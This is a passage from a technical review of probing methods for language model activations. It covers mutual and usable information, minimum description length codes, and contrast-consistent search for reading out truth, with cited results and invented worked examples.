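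Zhu and Rudzicz also conclude that gain and selectivity are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe, and Belinkov repeats this in his review. The evidence is weak, because the rank correlation between the two criteria across more than 10,000 probe settings was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. Zhu and Rudzicz call this high agreement because selectivity measured by accuracy correlates just as weakly with selectivity measured by cross-entropy. Their derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the activations. That assumption fits labels shuffled across examples, but Hewitt and Liang's control labels depend on the word, which the activations encode.

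### What BERT added to word vectors

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* tested a multilingual version of BERT, a language model that reads the words on both sides of each word. The main baseline was fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. For each estimate, the researchers trained 50 multilayer probes of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. The probes predicted parts of speech in eleven languages, and also dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between a word and its parent, such as "subject". The table shows some of the results in bits.

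| Task | Entropy of labels | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

On parts of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and by less than 9% of the label entropy. On dependency labels it was ahead in every language, but its largest lead, in English, was 12%. The paper concludes that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline does.

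These percentages make BERT's contribution look small because they are shares of the total entropy, most of which the word alone resolves. In English, fastText left 1.00 bit of uncertainty about dependency labels and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText.

True gains cannot be negative, and the paper attributes the negative estimates to the difficulty of training probes on limited data. A second baseline shows how large this effect can be. It gave each word a random vector, which the researchers adjusted while training the probe. BERT beat this baseline on parts of speech in all eleven languages. But a random vector identifies a word as well as a fastText vector does, so with perfect probes the two baselines would have the same loss. For English parts of speech, the loss was 0.64 bits with random vectors and 0.39 bits with fastText.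 This gap of 0.25 bits is larger than BERT's estimated gain over fastText. The fastText vectors had been trained on a large amount of text and already reflected which words behave alike, so the probe had less to learn.

### Information that a limited probe can use

The paper ends with a call for researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) go further and deny that the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information. They point out that giving each sentence its own arbitrary integer would encode as much information about any property as BERT's activations do, but would be far less useful.

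Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had already proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in cipher. In Shannon's theory, the messages carry full information about the enemy's plans, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Xu and the other researchers instead fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of probes and ask how well its best member can do:

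$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(t \mid r)\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest expected loss that the family can reach without the activations as input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. For smaller families, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

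In the earlier negation example, the activations record the underlying fact and the word "not" separately. If all four combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the activations and truth is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better than assign 0.5 to every input, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. If a later layer combines the two features into one that tracks truth, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. A multilayer probe would give 1 bit at both layers and so would not reveal the change.

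Researchers can estimate usable information as before, by training a probe and subtracting its held-out loss from the entropy. With a linear probe, the result is now an estimate of the information that linear probes can use, rather than a loose lower bound on the mutual information. Xu and colleagues also prove that estimates from a sample approach the true value as the sample grows, provided the family of probes is not too complex.

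The drawback is that someone has to choose the family. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) proposes that the probe copy the architecture of the network component that might use the information. This suits the question of what the network could do with its own activations, though a component that could use information may still ignore it.

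Hewitt and colleagues also improve on the gain as a measure. If activations recorded a word's part of speech only where the word alone didn't determine it, a probe on them would do worse than one on plain word vectors, because most words are unambiguous. The estimated gain would then be negative. Conditional probing instead trains one probe on both the baseline and the activations, and another on the baseline alone. The difference in their performance estimates what the activations add to the baseline.

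Conditional probing helps with the question Hewitt and Liang left open about ELMo's layers. Measured against word vectors in the usual way, the first contextual layer had 0.20 bits of usable information about fine-grained parts of speech and the second had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.21 and 0.20. Most of the first layer's advantage over the second was therefore information the word vectors already provided, as Hewitt and Liang suspected, but the second layer still had slightly less usable information.

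Usable information still does not account for how many labelled examples a probe needs. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, concede that with unlimited data and computation there would be no point in using a pretrained network. They measure how much information a learner with no prior knowledge of the task can extract after a given number of examples. With very few examples, this learner overfitted to BERT's activations and predicted worse than if it had ignored them and used only the label frequencies. The code lengths that Voita and Titov introduced in 2020 are also shorter when a probe learns quickly from the activations.

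### Accuracy against complexity

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, treat accuracy and simplicity as separate goals. They argue that judging activations by accuracy alone brings back the data-processing problem. Judging them by simplicity alone is no better, because a vector that only identifies the word then scores best. For English, looking up each word's label in the training data gets 86% of parts of speech and 68% of dependency labels right.

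They therefore train many probes on each kind of vector and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They compare BERT with word vectors by measuring the area under each frontier. Their measures of complexity include the size of a linear probe's weights and how accurately a probe fits its training data when the labels are shuffled. The second measure works on large collections of tagged words but not on small sets of statements.

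When probe complexity is measured by weight size, fastText and vectors that only identify the word beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task being too easy and switch to full dependency parsing, where the probe must find the parent of every word in a sentence. Using shuffled labels to measure complexity, they found an area of 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText in English. BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but slightly behind in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27). The ranking of BERT and word vectors therefore depends heavily on the task, and a different measure of complexity could also change it.

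### Baselines that read only the text

Probes for the correctness of a model's answers need a similar comparison, since an answer's wording may reveal whether it is right. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) compares probes on the activations of small language models with a classifier that uses ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. The models' task was to write the conclusion of a logical argument. With correctness labels from keyword matching, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856. With labels from two stronger language models, the classifier scored much higher than the probe on a four-billion-parameter model, 0.947 to 0.818 under a strict definition of correctness and 0.970 to 0.837 under a lenient one.

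The probe scored high because these models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which anyone could see without looking inside the model. Adding the activations to the ten features brought no improvement, so the activations also failed the kind of test used in conditional probing. The probe's high score is therefore no evidence that the activations contain anything else about correctness, although Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't rule it out.

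The result was different when they gave the model a conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half the conclusions were wrong. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and 0.642 for a separate text-encoding network. Part of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusions themselves, because a probe still reached 0.817 when the model never saw the premises. But on conclusions that differed from the correct one only in who did what to whom, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The model's own output also contained much of the signal, since the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887 without any probe.

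The benefit of using activations also varies between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, and compared each probe with the best of four baselines that did not use the activations. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points on his main set of questions, which is within the noise. On Llama 3.2 3B, it won by 21 to 25 points on two other sets.

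Whether a probe beats a text baseline depends on the baseline as much as on the activations. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well. The data-processing inequality implies that a good enough reader of the full input can always match a probe. When a probe beats word counts or ten surface features, the network has computed something that those simple baselines cannot, but the information was already in the text.

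## Minimum description length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, argue that researchers should judge a probe by both its accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it. Mutual information does not measure this effort, so it cannot show an advantage of the activations over the text, from which a perfect probe could learn just as much about truth. If the activations already encode whether a statement is true, a probe may need only a few examples to read off the answer, but if they only identify the words, the probe has to learn the relevant facts, such as geography, from the labels. Given enough labels, both probes could reach the same accuracy.

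Earlier researchers adjusted their probing setups manually to account for effort. Some, such as Hewitt and Liang, used smaller probes, while others used less training data. Voita and Titov instead measured both accuracy and effort in bits.

### The sender and the receiver

Alice has the activations and labels for 1,000 statements, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes 1 bit if there are two classes, or $\log_2 K$ bits if there are $K$. If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, a label that the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the total is the probe's cross-entropy loss summed over the labels.

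But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice has to communicate it to him too. A probe that has stored hundreds of arbitrary answers takes more bits to describe than one that has learned a simple rule. The code length, or description length, covers both the labels and the probe. Voita and Titov calculate how long the message would be without actually sending it.

A counting argument shows why a short code is good evidence that labels follow some regularity in the activations. Different labellings need different messages, so at most $2^L$ labellings can have messages of $L$ bits or fewer. A linear probe can fit all $2^{1000}$ labellings of 1,000 statements, but if Alice and Bob agree on a code before she sees the labels, she can send at most $2^{230}$ of those labellings in 230 bits or fewer. The probability that labels chosen by coin tosses would be among them is at most $2^{-770}$. If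 Alice can send the labels in 230 bits, they therefore almost certainly follow some regularity in the activations, whatever the probe's capacity. Trying many probes barely weakens this conclusion, because if Alice tries 100 and uses the best, she needs only 7 more bits to tell Bob which one it was.

### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice pays for the weights directly. She could round every weight to an agreed precision and send it, but this would be wasteful, because the predictions hardly depend on the exact values of most weights. Instead, Alice and Bob agree in advance on a prior $\alpha$, a probability distribution over the weights. Training produces another distribution $\beta$, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the rest. If $p_w$ is the probability that a probe with weights $w$ gives to a label, the code length is

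$$L^{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \beta}\!\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{p_w(y_j \mid h_j)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the number of bits needed to encode the weights, and the rest is the number needed to encode the labels. A weight that stays at its prior adds no bits. Training minimizes the total, so it should make a weight more precise only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight. Voita and Titov use a version that also removes hidden units that add more bits than they save, so the size of the final probe is another indication of effort.

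### The online code

In the online code, Alice never sends any weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. Both of them then train on that block and end up with identical probes, which Alice uses to send the next block more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at labels $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S = n$, and $q_s$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $t_s$ labels gives to a new label, then

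$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=2}^{S} \; \sum_{j=t_{s-1}+1}^{t_s} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{s-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

A probe that needs many examples makes the code longer because Alice pays for its poor predictions along the way.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 statements concern 300 cities and that half of the statements are true. The network represents truth, so truth is a regular property of its activations. As a control, each city also has one random label, which the probe has to memorize. In this invented case, Alice sends the labels in four blocks:

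| Block | Labels Bob already has | Truth (regular) | Random label per city (memorized) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 labels | 0 | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits | 100 × 1.0 = 100 bits |
| 100 labels | 100 | 100 × 0.3 = 30 bits | 100 × 0.9 = 90 bits |
| 200 labels | 200 | 200 × 0.2 = 40 bits | 200 × 0.7 = 140 bits |
| 600 labels | 400 | 600 × 0.1 = 60 bits | 600 × 0.4 = 240 bits |
| Total | | 230 bits | 570 bits |

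Later random labels take fewer bits to send because cities recur. With more statements, the probe would eventually be trained on every city and could match the accuracy of the truth probe, but Alice would already have sent the extra 340 bits. If each statement had its own coin-toss label, earlier labels would not help predict later ones, and the code would take at least 1,000 bits on average.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, show a similar effect with images. They overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and always used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 images, networks given only the red channel did not clearly outperform networks given two or three channels. But the code for the red-only network was about 430 bits shorter. Most of that difference arose in the first 2,000 examples, while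 the other networks were learning to ignore the irrelevant digits.

### Results on ELMo

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task on ELMo, along with its control task, which gives each word a fixed random tag. Their main probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. ELMo's layer 0 contains word vectors that do not depend on context, and its layers 1 and 2 are contextual. Each table cell gives the result for real tags, then for random tags.

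| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies of 97.5% and 91.9% look close, but the codes for random tags are more than five times as long as those for real tags. The variational method also kept far fewer hidden units for real tags (55 and 35 in the two layers) than for random tags (272 and 260).

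On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, even though both codes were shorter for real tags. Voita and Titov describe the codes for random tags as at least twice as long as those for real tags, but on this layer they were only 1.6 and 1.7 times as long.

Part of the gap is inevitable because random tags can't be compressed. Alice has to send each new word's tag at least once, however good the activations are. So we learn more about ELMo from the short code for real tags than from the long code for random ones.

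Code length also ranks the contextual layers differently from selectivity. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more selective on layer 2, but both codes for real tags are shorter on layer 1. The control codes are shorter there too, which fits Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that words are easier to identify from layer 1. A probe could use word identity to learn real tags faster, so a short code doesn't show how much of layer 1's advantage comes from grammatical information that ELMo has computed.

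Another comparison replaced ELMo's contextual layers with random weights and used a larger tagging dataset. Accuracy on layer 1 was 97.8% with the trained network and 95.7% with the random one. The online code was about 50% longer with the random network, at 294 kilobits compared with 192.

### Stability across probe sizes and seeds

Voita and Titov claim that code length, unlike accuracy, does not require a search for the right probe settings. To test this, they used ten probes with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. For real tags on layer 1, the variational code stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits and the online code between 87 and 96. Accuracy was just as steady, at 97.5% to 97.8%. Code length was more useful for comparing real tags with random ones. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes were more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for random tags was longer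 with all ten.

The length of the control codes varied a good deal between probes. On layer 1, the online code for random tags grew from 477 to 790 kilobits as the probe's single hidden layer shrank from 1,000 units to 50. The ranking of real and random tags stayed the same, but the gap between them varied in size. All ten probes were multilayer, so the test does not show how a linear probe would compare.

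Code length was more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, the probe was more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was less accurate on layer 1 (97.38% against 97.48%). Across five seeds, the code lengths for the layers stayed well apart.

### Choices that still affect the code

Besides probe size, researchers have to choose a prior, which also affects the length of the variational code. Suppose Alice has to send a weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the weight takes 3.3 bits. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the same weight takes 5.9 bits. For 1,000 balanced binary labels, a probe can save Alice at most 1,000 bits, which is enough to encode about 300 such weights under the narrow prior and 170 under the wide one. A linear probe on Llama-3-8B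 has 4,096 weights, so the prior could largely determine the result.

Voita and Titov take the agreement between their two codes as a sign of reliability. The codes agree on the tagging experiments, but not on all of the other tasks. For coreference, which means deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code on layer 2 was shorter for the random network than for the trained one (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code was shorter for the trained network (55 against 65). The codes also rank layers 1 and 2 differently for recognizing named entities and for classifying relations, though by small margins.

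The online code requires a choice of block sizes. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the labels and roughly doubled the total each time. Their first block for ELMo was about 950 words, but with 1,000 statements it would be a single statement. A flexible probe fits a handful of labels perfectly and can become overconfident. If it then gives a correct label a probability of 0.001, that label adds about 10 bits to the code length. Larger first blocks avoid this problem but change the result. If Alice merged the first two blocks in the invented example, the code length would rise from 230 to 300 bits for truth and from 570 to 580 bits for the random city labels. The gap would shrink from 340 bits to 280 with the same activations and probe.

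Code length also depends on the training procedure. Bornschein and colleagues kept updating one network as labels arrived, instead of retraining it from scratch for each block, and adjusted its confidence along the way. On handwritten digits, their code was a quarter shorter than one published in 2018 for the same architecture, although both networks had a test error of 0.5%. The networks were whole image classifiers, but the code works the same way for probes. A published code length is therefore an upper bound that better training could lower, and code lengths are comparable only when researchers compute them by the same procedure.

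### The critique by Whitney and colleagues

The most serious objection is that the ranking of representations can change with the size of the dataset. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples. The online code length is approximately the area under this curve up to the size of the dataset.

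They construct a case where this must happen. One representation is the correct label with some random errors. The other is a string of $d$ bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. With few examples, the noisy label gives the shorter code. But after somewhat more than $d$ examples, a learner can almost certainly solve a system of equations for the hidden subset and predict every later label perfectly. The string's code then stops growing, so it eventually becomes the shorter one. On a large dataset, the string therefore scores better even though the probe has to do all the work of computing the label, which code length was supposed to penalize.

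The same thing happens more gradually on real data. As the dataset grows, learning accounts for a smaller and smaller share of the code length. If two representations allow different final losses, the one with the lower loss will give the shorter code on a large enough dataset, however hard the task was to learn from it.

Whitney and colleagues also found that the ranking of ELMo's layers 0 and 1 reversed with more data. With 461 labelled words, layer 0 had the shortest code, and the codes for layers 1 and 2 were 14% and 15% longer. With 474,838 words, layer 1 had the shortest code, and layer 0's was 76% longer. A truth dataset of 1,000 statements is much closer to the small end of this range. Binary labels may need fewer examples than parts of speech, but a ranking from 1,000 statements may still not hold with 100,000.

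Taking the ratio of the description length to the length of a code without a probe does not solve the problem, because the ratio still depends on the number of labels. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses such a ratio to compare datasets of different sizes and calls it a compression score. In the invented example, the score for truth would be 1.5 after 200 labels, 2.4 after 400 and 4.3 after all 1,000. Readers also have to check which length is divided by which, because *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses the same name for the inverse ratio.

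Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ and count only the bits above it. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after $i$ examples, the surplus description length is

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\left(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\right)$$

Once a probe reaches the target, further data add nothing to the surplus. With a target of 0.2 bits in the invented example, the surplus is 90 bits for the truth labels. It is at least 370 bits for the random city labels, because that probe is still at 0.4 bits when the labels run out. On ELMo, with a target of 0.1, layer 1 needed 237,967 words and layer 2 needed all 474,838, while layer 0 never reached the target. With 461 words, no layer reached it, so researchers could conclude that the dataset was too small instead of ranking the layers anyway. However, researchers have to choose the target, and Whitney and colleagues acknowledge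 that the result still depends on the probe and how it is trained.

### Later answers to the critique

Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023), in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, address the choice of probe by combining many probes' predictions of each label. The probes range from linear ones to networks with seven hidden layers. The combination gives more weight to probes that have predicted well so far, and it can switch from simple probes to larger ones as data accumulate. The description length includes the extra bits needed for switching.

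They tested this on networks that process images. By accuracy, one network's average rank was third out of six with linear probes and fifth with multilayer probes, although many of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The combined code produces a single ranking without requiring a choice of probe. It still depends on the size of the dataset and, in principle, on the order of the examples, though they found that order caused little trouble in practice.

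Surplus description length assumes that researchers can collect data until the probe reaches the target. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, avoid this requirement by subtracting what the final model would pay for the same number of new labels:

$$\text{EDL} = L^{\text{online}} - n \cdot L_{\text{test}}$$

They developed the measure for fine-tuning language models, but it also applies to probes. If the final probes in the invented example still need 0.1 and 0.4 bits per new label, the excess is 130 bits for truth and 170 bits for the random city labels. For coin-toss labels it is about zero, because nothing the probe learns helps with new statements. Voita and Titov had estimated the probe's share of the online code similarly, but they subtracted the final probe's loss on its training data. If a probe fitted the coin-toss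 labels perfectly, their method would attribute all 1,000 bits to the probe.

Excess description length separates effort from remaining error, so it can't replace accuracy. It is zero both for a property that the probe never learns and for one that it predicts perfectly from the start. It also varies with the training algorithm and the order of the examples. Donoway and colleagues accept the dependence on the algorithm because training procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information.

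### Uses in 2026

Researchers now use online codes beyond grammar. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that highlight important words reveal if a model answered from the supplied text or from memory. They trained a probe on the highlighting scores and reported bits per label. They also reported an estimate of mutual information, which they considered prone to overfitting. The two measures showed similar trends.

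In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series. They gave it sine waves of 2 to 250 hertz and trained linear probes to tell higher from lower frequencies in seven bands. In the four internal blocks, the online code was almost 100% shorter than a code without a probe. The code was longer at the output layer than in the blocks, especially for low frequencies, so frequency was easier to extract inside the model than from its output. Accuracy at the output layer ranged from 86% to 99.5%.

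Pagani and colleagues chose the training settings by running 100 trials and keeping the shortest code, so in practice they did tune the probe. This hardly affects their evidence that a regularity exists, since specifying one of 100 settings takes only 7 bits. Their evidence that the probe is selective is weaker. They replaced the real labels with random ones and found that the code was no shorter than without a probe. If they drew a new label for each example, as the result suggests, this control has the same flaw as shuffled labels. Each frequency recurred in many waves with different starting points, so assigning one random label to each frequency would have shown how many bits the probe needed to memorize the labels.

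## Consistency-trained probes and the claim behind them

Researchers need labels to calculate selectivity, usable information or code length. Burns and colleagues train their CCS probe without labels, using the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one.

### The argument for consistency

If a network represents truth because it helps to predict text, the problem is to find that representation among all the others. Suppose a model reads "Is Paris in France?" followed by "Yes" in one input and by "No" in another. The inputs have the same topic, style and sentence structure, but they differ in truth because exactly one of the answers is right. A probe that gives them opposite values can't be relying only on what they share. Burns and colleagues expected few features in a language model other than truth to pass this test.

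If they were right, the probe could learn from questions that no human can answer, because the law holds for those questions too.

The method works only if some direction in the model's activations separates true inputs from false ones. This requires the model to evaluate whether what it reads is true, not just be capable of doing so. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when models do this.

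### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

CCS first turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, one input ending in "Yes" and one in "No". Other opposites work too, such as "positive" and "negative" for the sentiment of a film review. CCS then records the model's activations at the last token of each input, $h_i^+$ for "Yes" and $h_i^-$ for "No".

These activations differ because one input is true and the other false, but also because they end in different words. To remove the effect of the words, CCS centres the two groups separately. It subtracts the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and does the same for "No":

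$$\tilde h_i^+ = h_i^+ - \mu^+ \qquad \tilde h_i^- = h_i^- - \mu^-$$

Suppose one entry of the activations is always 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", while another is 1 for true inputs and −1 for false ones. If half of the correct answers are "Yes", centring sets the first entry to zero everywhere and leaves the second unchanged. If every correct answer were "Yes", centring would set the second entry to zero too, removing the information about truth. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets, which itself requires labels.

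Without separate centring, the method can fail completely. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found that the constant difference between "Yes" and "No" activations was typically 1.7 times as large as the variation between statements. A probe can then output almost 1 for every "Yes" and almost 0 for every "No", whatever the question. Such a probe had a loss of about 0.0001, compared with about 0.01 for probes that tracked truth, so choosing the probe with the lowest loss would have selected a useless one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses a stronger safeguard than centring by erasing everything that a linear probe could use to tell the two endings apart.

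Next, CCS trains a linear probe, $p = \sigma(w \cdot \tilde h + b)$, on the centred activations. If $p^+$ and $p^-$ are its outputs for the two members of a pair, the loss for that pair is

$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two outputs sum to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for every input, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term, which is small when at least one output is close to zero. The confidence term is not enough on its own either, because a probe could minimize it by outputting 0 for every input.

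Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. The result depends on the random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss. To answer a question, they averaged the two estimates that "Yes" is correct:

$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^+ + (1 - p^-)\right]$$

The remaining step is to choose the sign. Flipping the sign of the weights and the bias turns every output $p$ into $1-p$, which swaps the probe's answers and hardly changes the loss. Training therefore can't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities on the test set and reported the better one. With 400 test questions, this raises the average score of pure guessing from 50% to 52%.

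Burns and colleagues also suggested a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in opposite groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. Whichever group the probe puts that statement in is the "false" group. This requires the model and the probe to handle compound statements, and they presented it only as possible in principle. In practice, researchers still use labels. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output from language models, trains CCS without labels and then uses the training labels to choose the sign. This choice takes only one bit of information from the labels, but it still requires labelled data.

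### Results in 2022 and later

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, covering tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and common-sense reasoning. They compared it with the models' own answers, adjusted so that each model chose both options equally often, and used a linear probe trained on labels as a ceiling. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

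Across the other five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, the models' own answers 67.2% and the supervised probe 83.7%. CCS beat the model's answers on four of the five. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for the models' answers.

Several experiments tested whether CCS merely recovered the model's output. In one, the prompt began with absurd answers, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This evidence is limited because the prompt had little effect on the other models' answers. Correct answers in the same position also had a similar effect on UnifiedQA, so the unusual prompt may have confused it without making it imitate falsehoods. In addition, CCS was robust only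 on activations from the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on activations from the part that writes the answer.

A test on DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, is more convincing. Burns and colleagues gave it product reviews with no blanks to fill and put the sentiment label in the middle of the prompt, so its output at the last token should have had little to do with the answer. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy, while their best method based on the output reached 71.6%.

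CCS probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on. Probes trained on product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly more than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This counts against the idea that CCS learns a quirk of each dataset, although Burns and colleagues centred the activations for each new dataset separately.

Later results are mixed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) measured CCS at 67% on school mathematics problems and 63% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Both figures use the best layer and the better sign. A newer method that also uses no labels scored 77% and 91%. Gorbett and colleagues found that CCS performed close to chance on models that had not been trained to follow instructions, with AUROC between 0.48 and 0.58.

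CCS results also still depend on the random starting weights. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3, and 70 of the probes reached at least 90% on new factual questions. The paper analyzed only those 70, and selecting them required labels. Choosing probes by their loss may not be a good substitute. Gorbett and colleagues instead discard runs whose outputs hardly vary between statements. Without this filter, the AUROC in one case ranged from 0.43 to 0.98 depending on how they split the data.

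### Why the loss rewards certainty

A method for reading a model's credences should be able to report that the model is 70% sure of a claim, but the CCS loss penalizes that answer.

| Output for "Yes" | Output for "No" | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
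| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The outputs 0.7 and 0.3 are coherent credences, but their loss is 0.09, while the loss for complete certainty is zero. Lowering the second output to 0.15 makes the pair incoherent but halves the loss. It also raises the averaged prediction from 0.7 to 0.775, so the less coherent and more certain answer has the lower loss.

If a probe has to give the same output $k$ for every input, its loss is

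$$(2k-1)^2 + k^2 = 5k^2 - 4k + 1$$

The loss is lowest at $k = 0.4$, where it equals 0.2. A probe that has learned nothing about the questions should output 0.5 for both answers, but the loss pushes both outputs towards "false".

Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence term as a second law of logic, the excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. The law doesn't require certainty about which it is: a person who gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads can still be sure that it will land either heads or not heads. Credences of 0.7 in a statement and 0.3 in its negation already satisfy the law because they sum to one.

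Scoring rules that reward honest credences, such as the payment scheme Herrmann and Levinstein describe, depend on what turns out to be true. The cross-entropy loss of a supervised probe does too. If the probe can't distinguish between a group of statements and 70% of them are true, it minimizes this loss by outputting 0.7 for each. The CCS loss does not depend on which statements are true, so it never penalizes overconfidence.

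Suppose a probe with no bias term outputs 0.7 and 0.3 for a pair. Multiplying its weights by five changes these outputs to about 0.99 and 0.01 and reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0.0002. The probe still reads the same direction and ranks the statements in the same order. Its probabilities therefore depend largely on how long the weights grow during training.

The ranking might still contain information about the model's confidence, but the outputs are not credences without further calibration, which Burns and colleagues left for future work. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) nevertheless interprets the output as "the model's internal estimate of the truth". *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) makes a weaker assumption, using the difference between the two activations along the probe's direction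 as a truth score without converting it to a probability.

### Two theorems about what the loss allows

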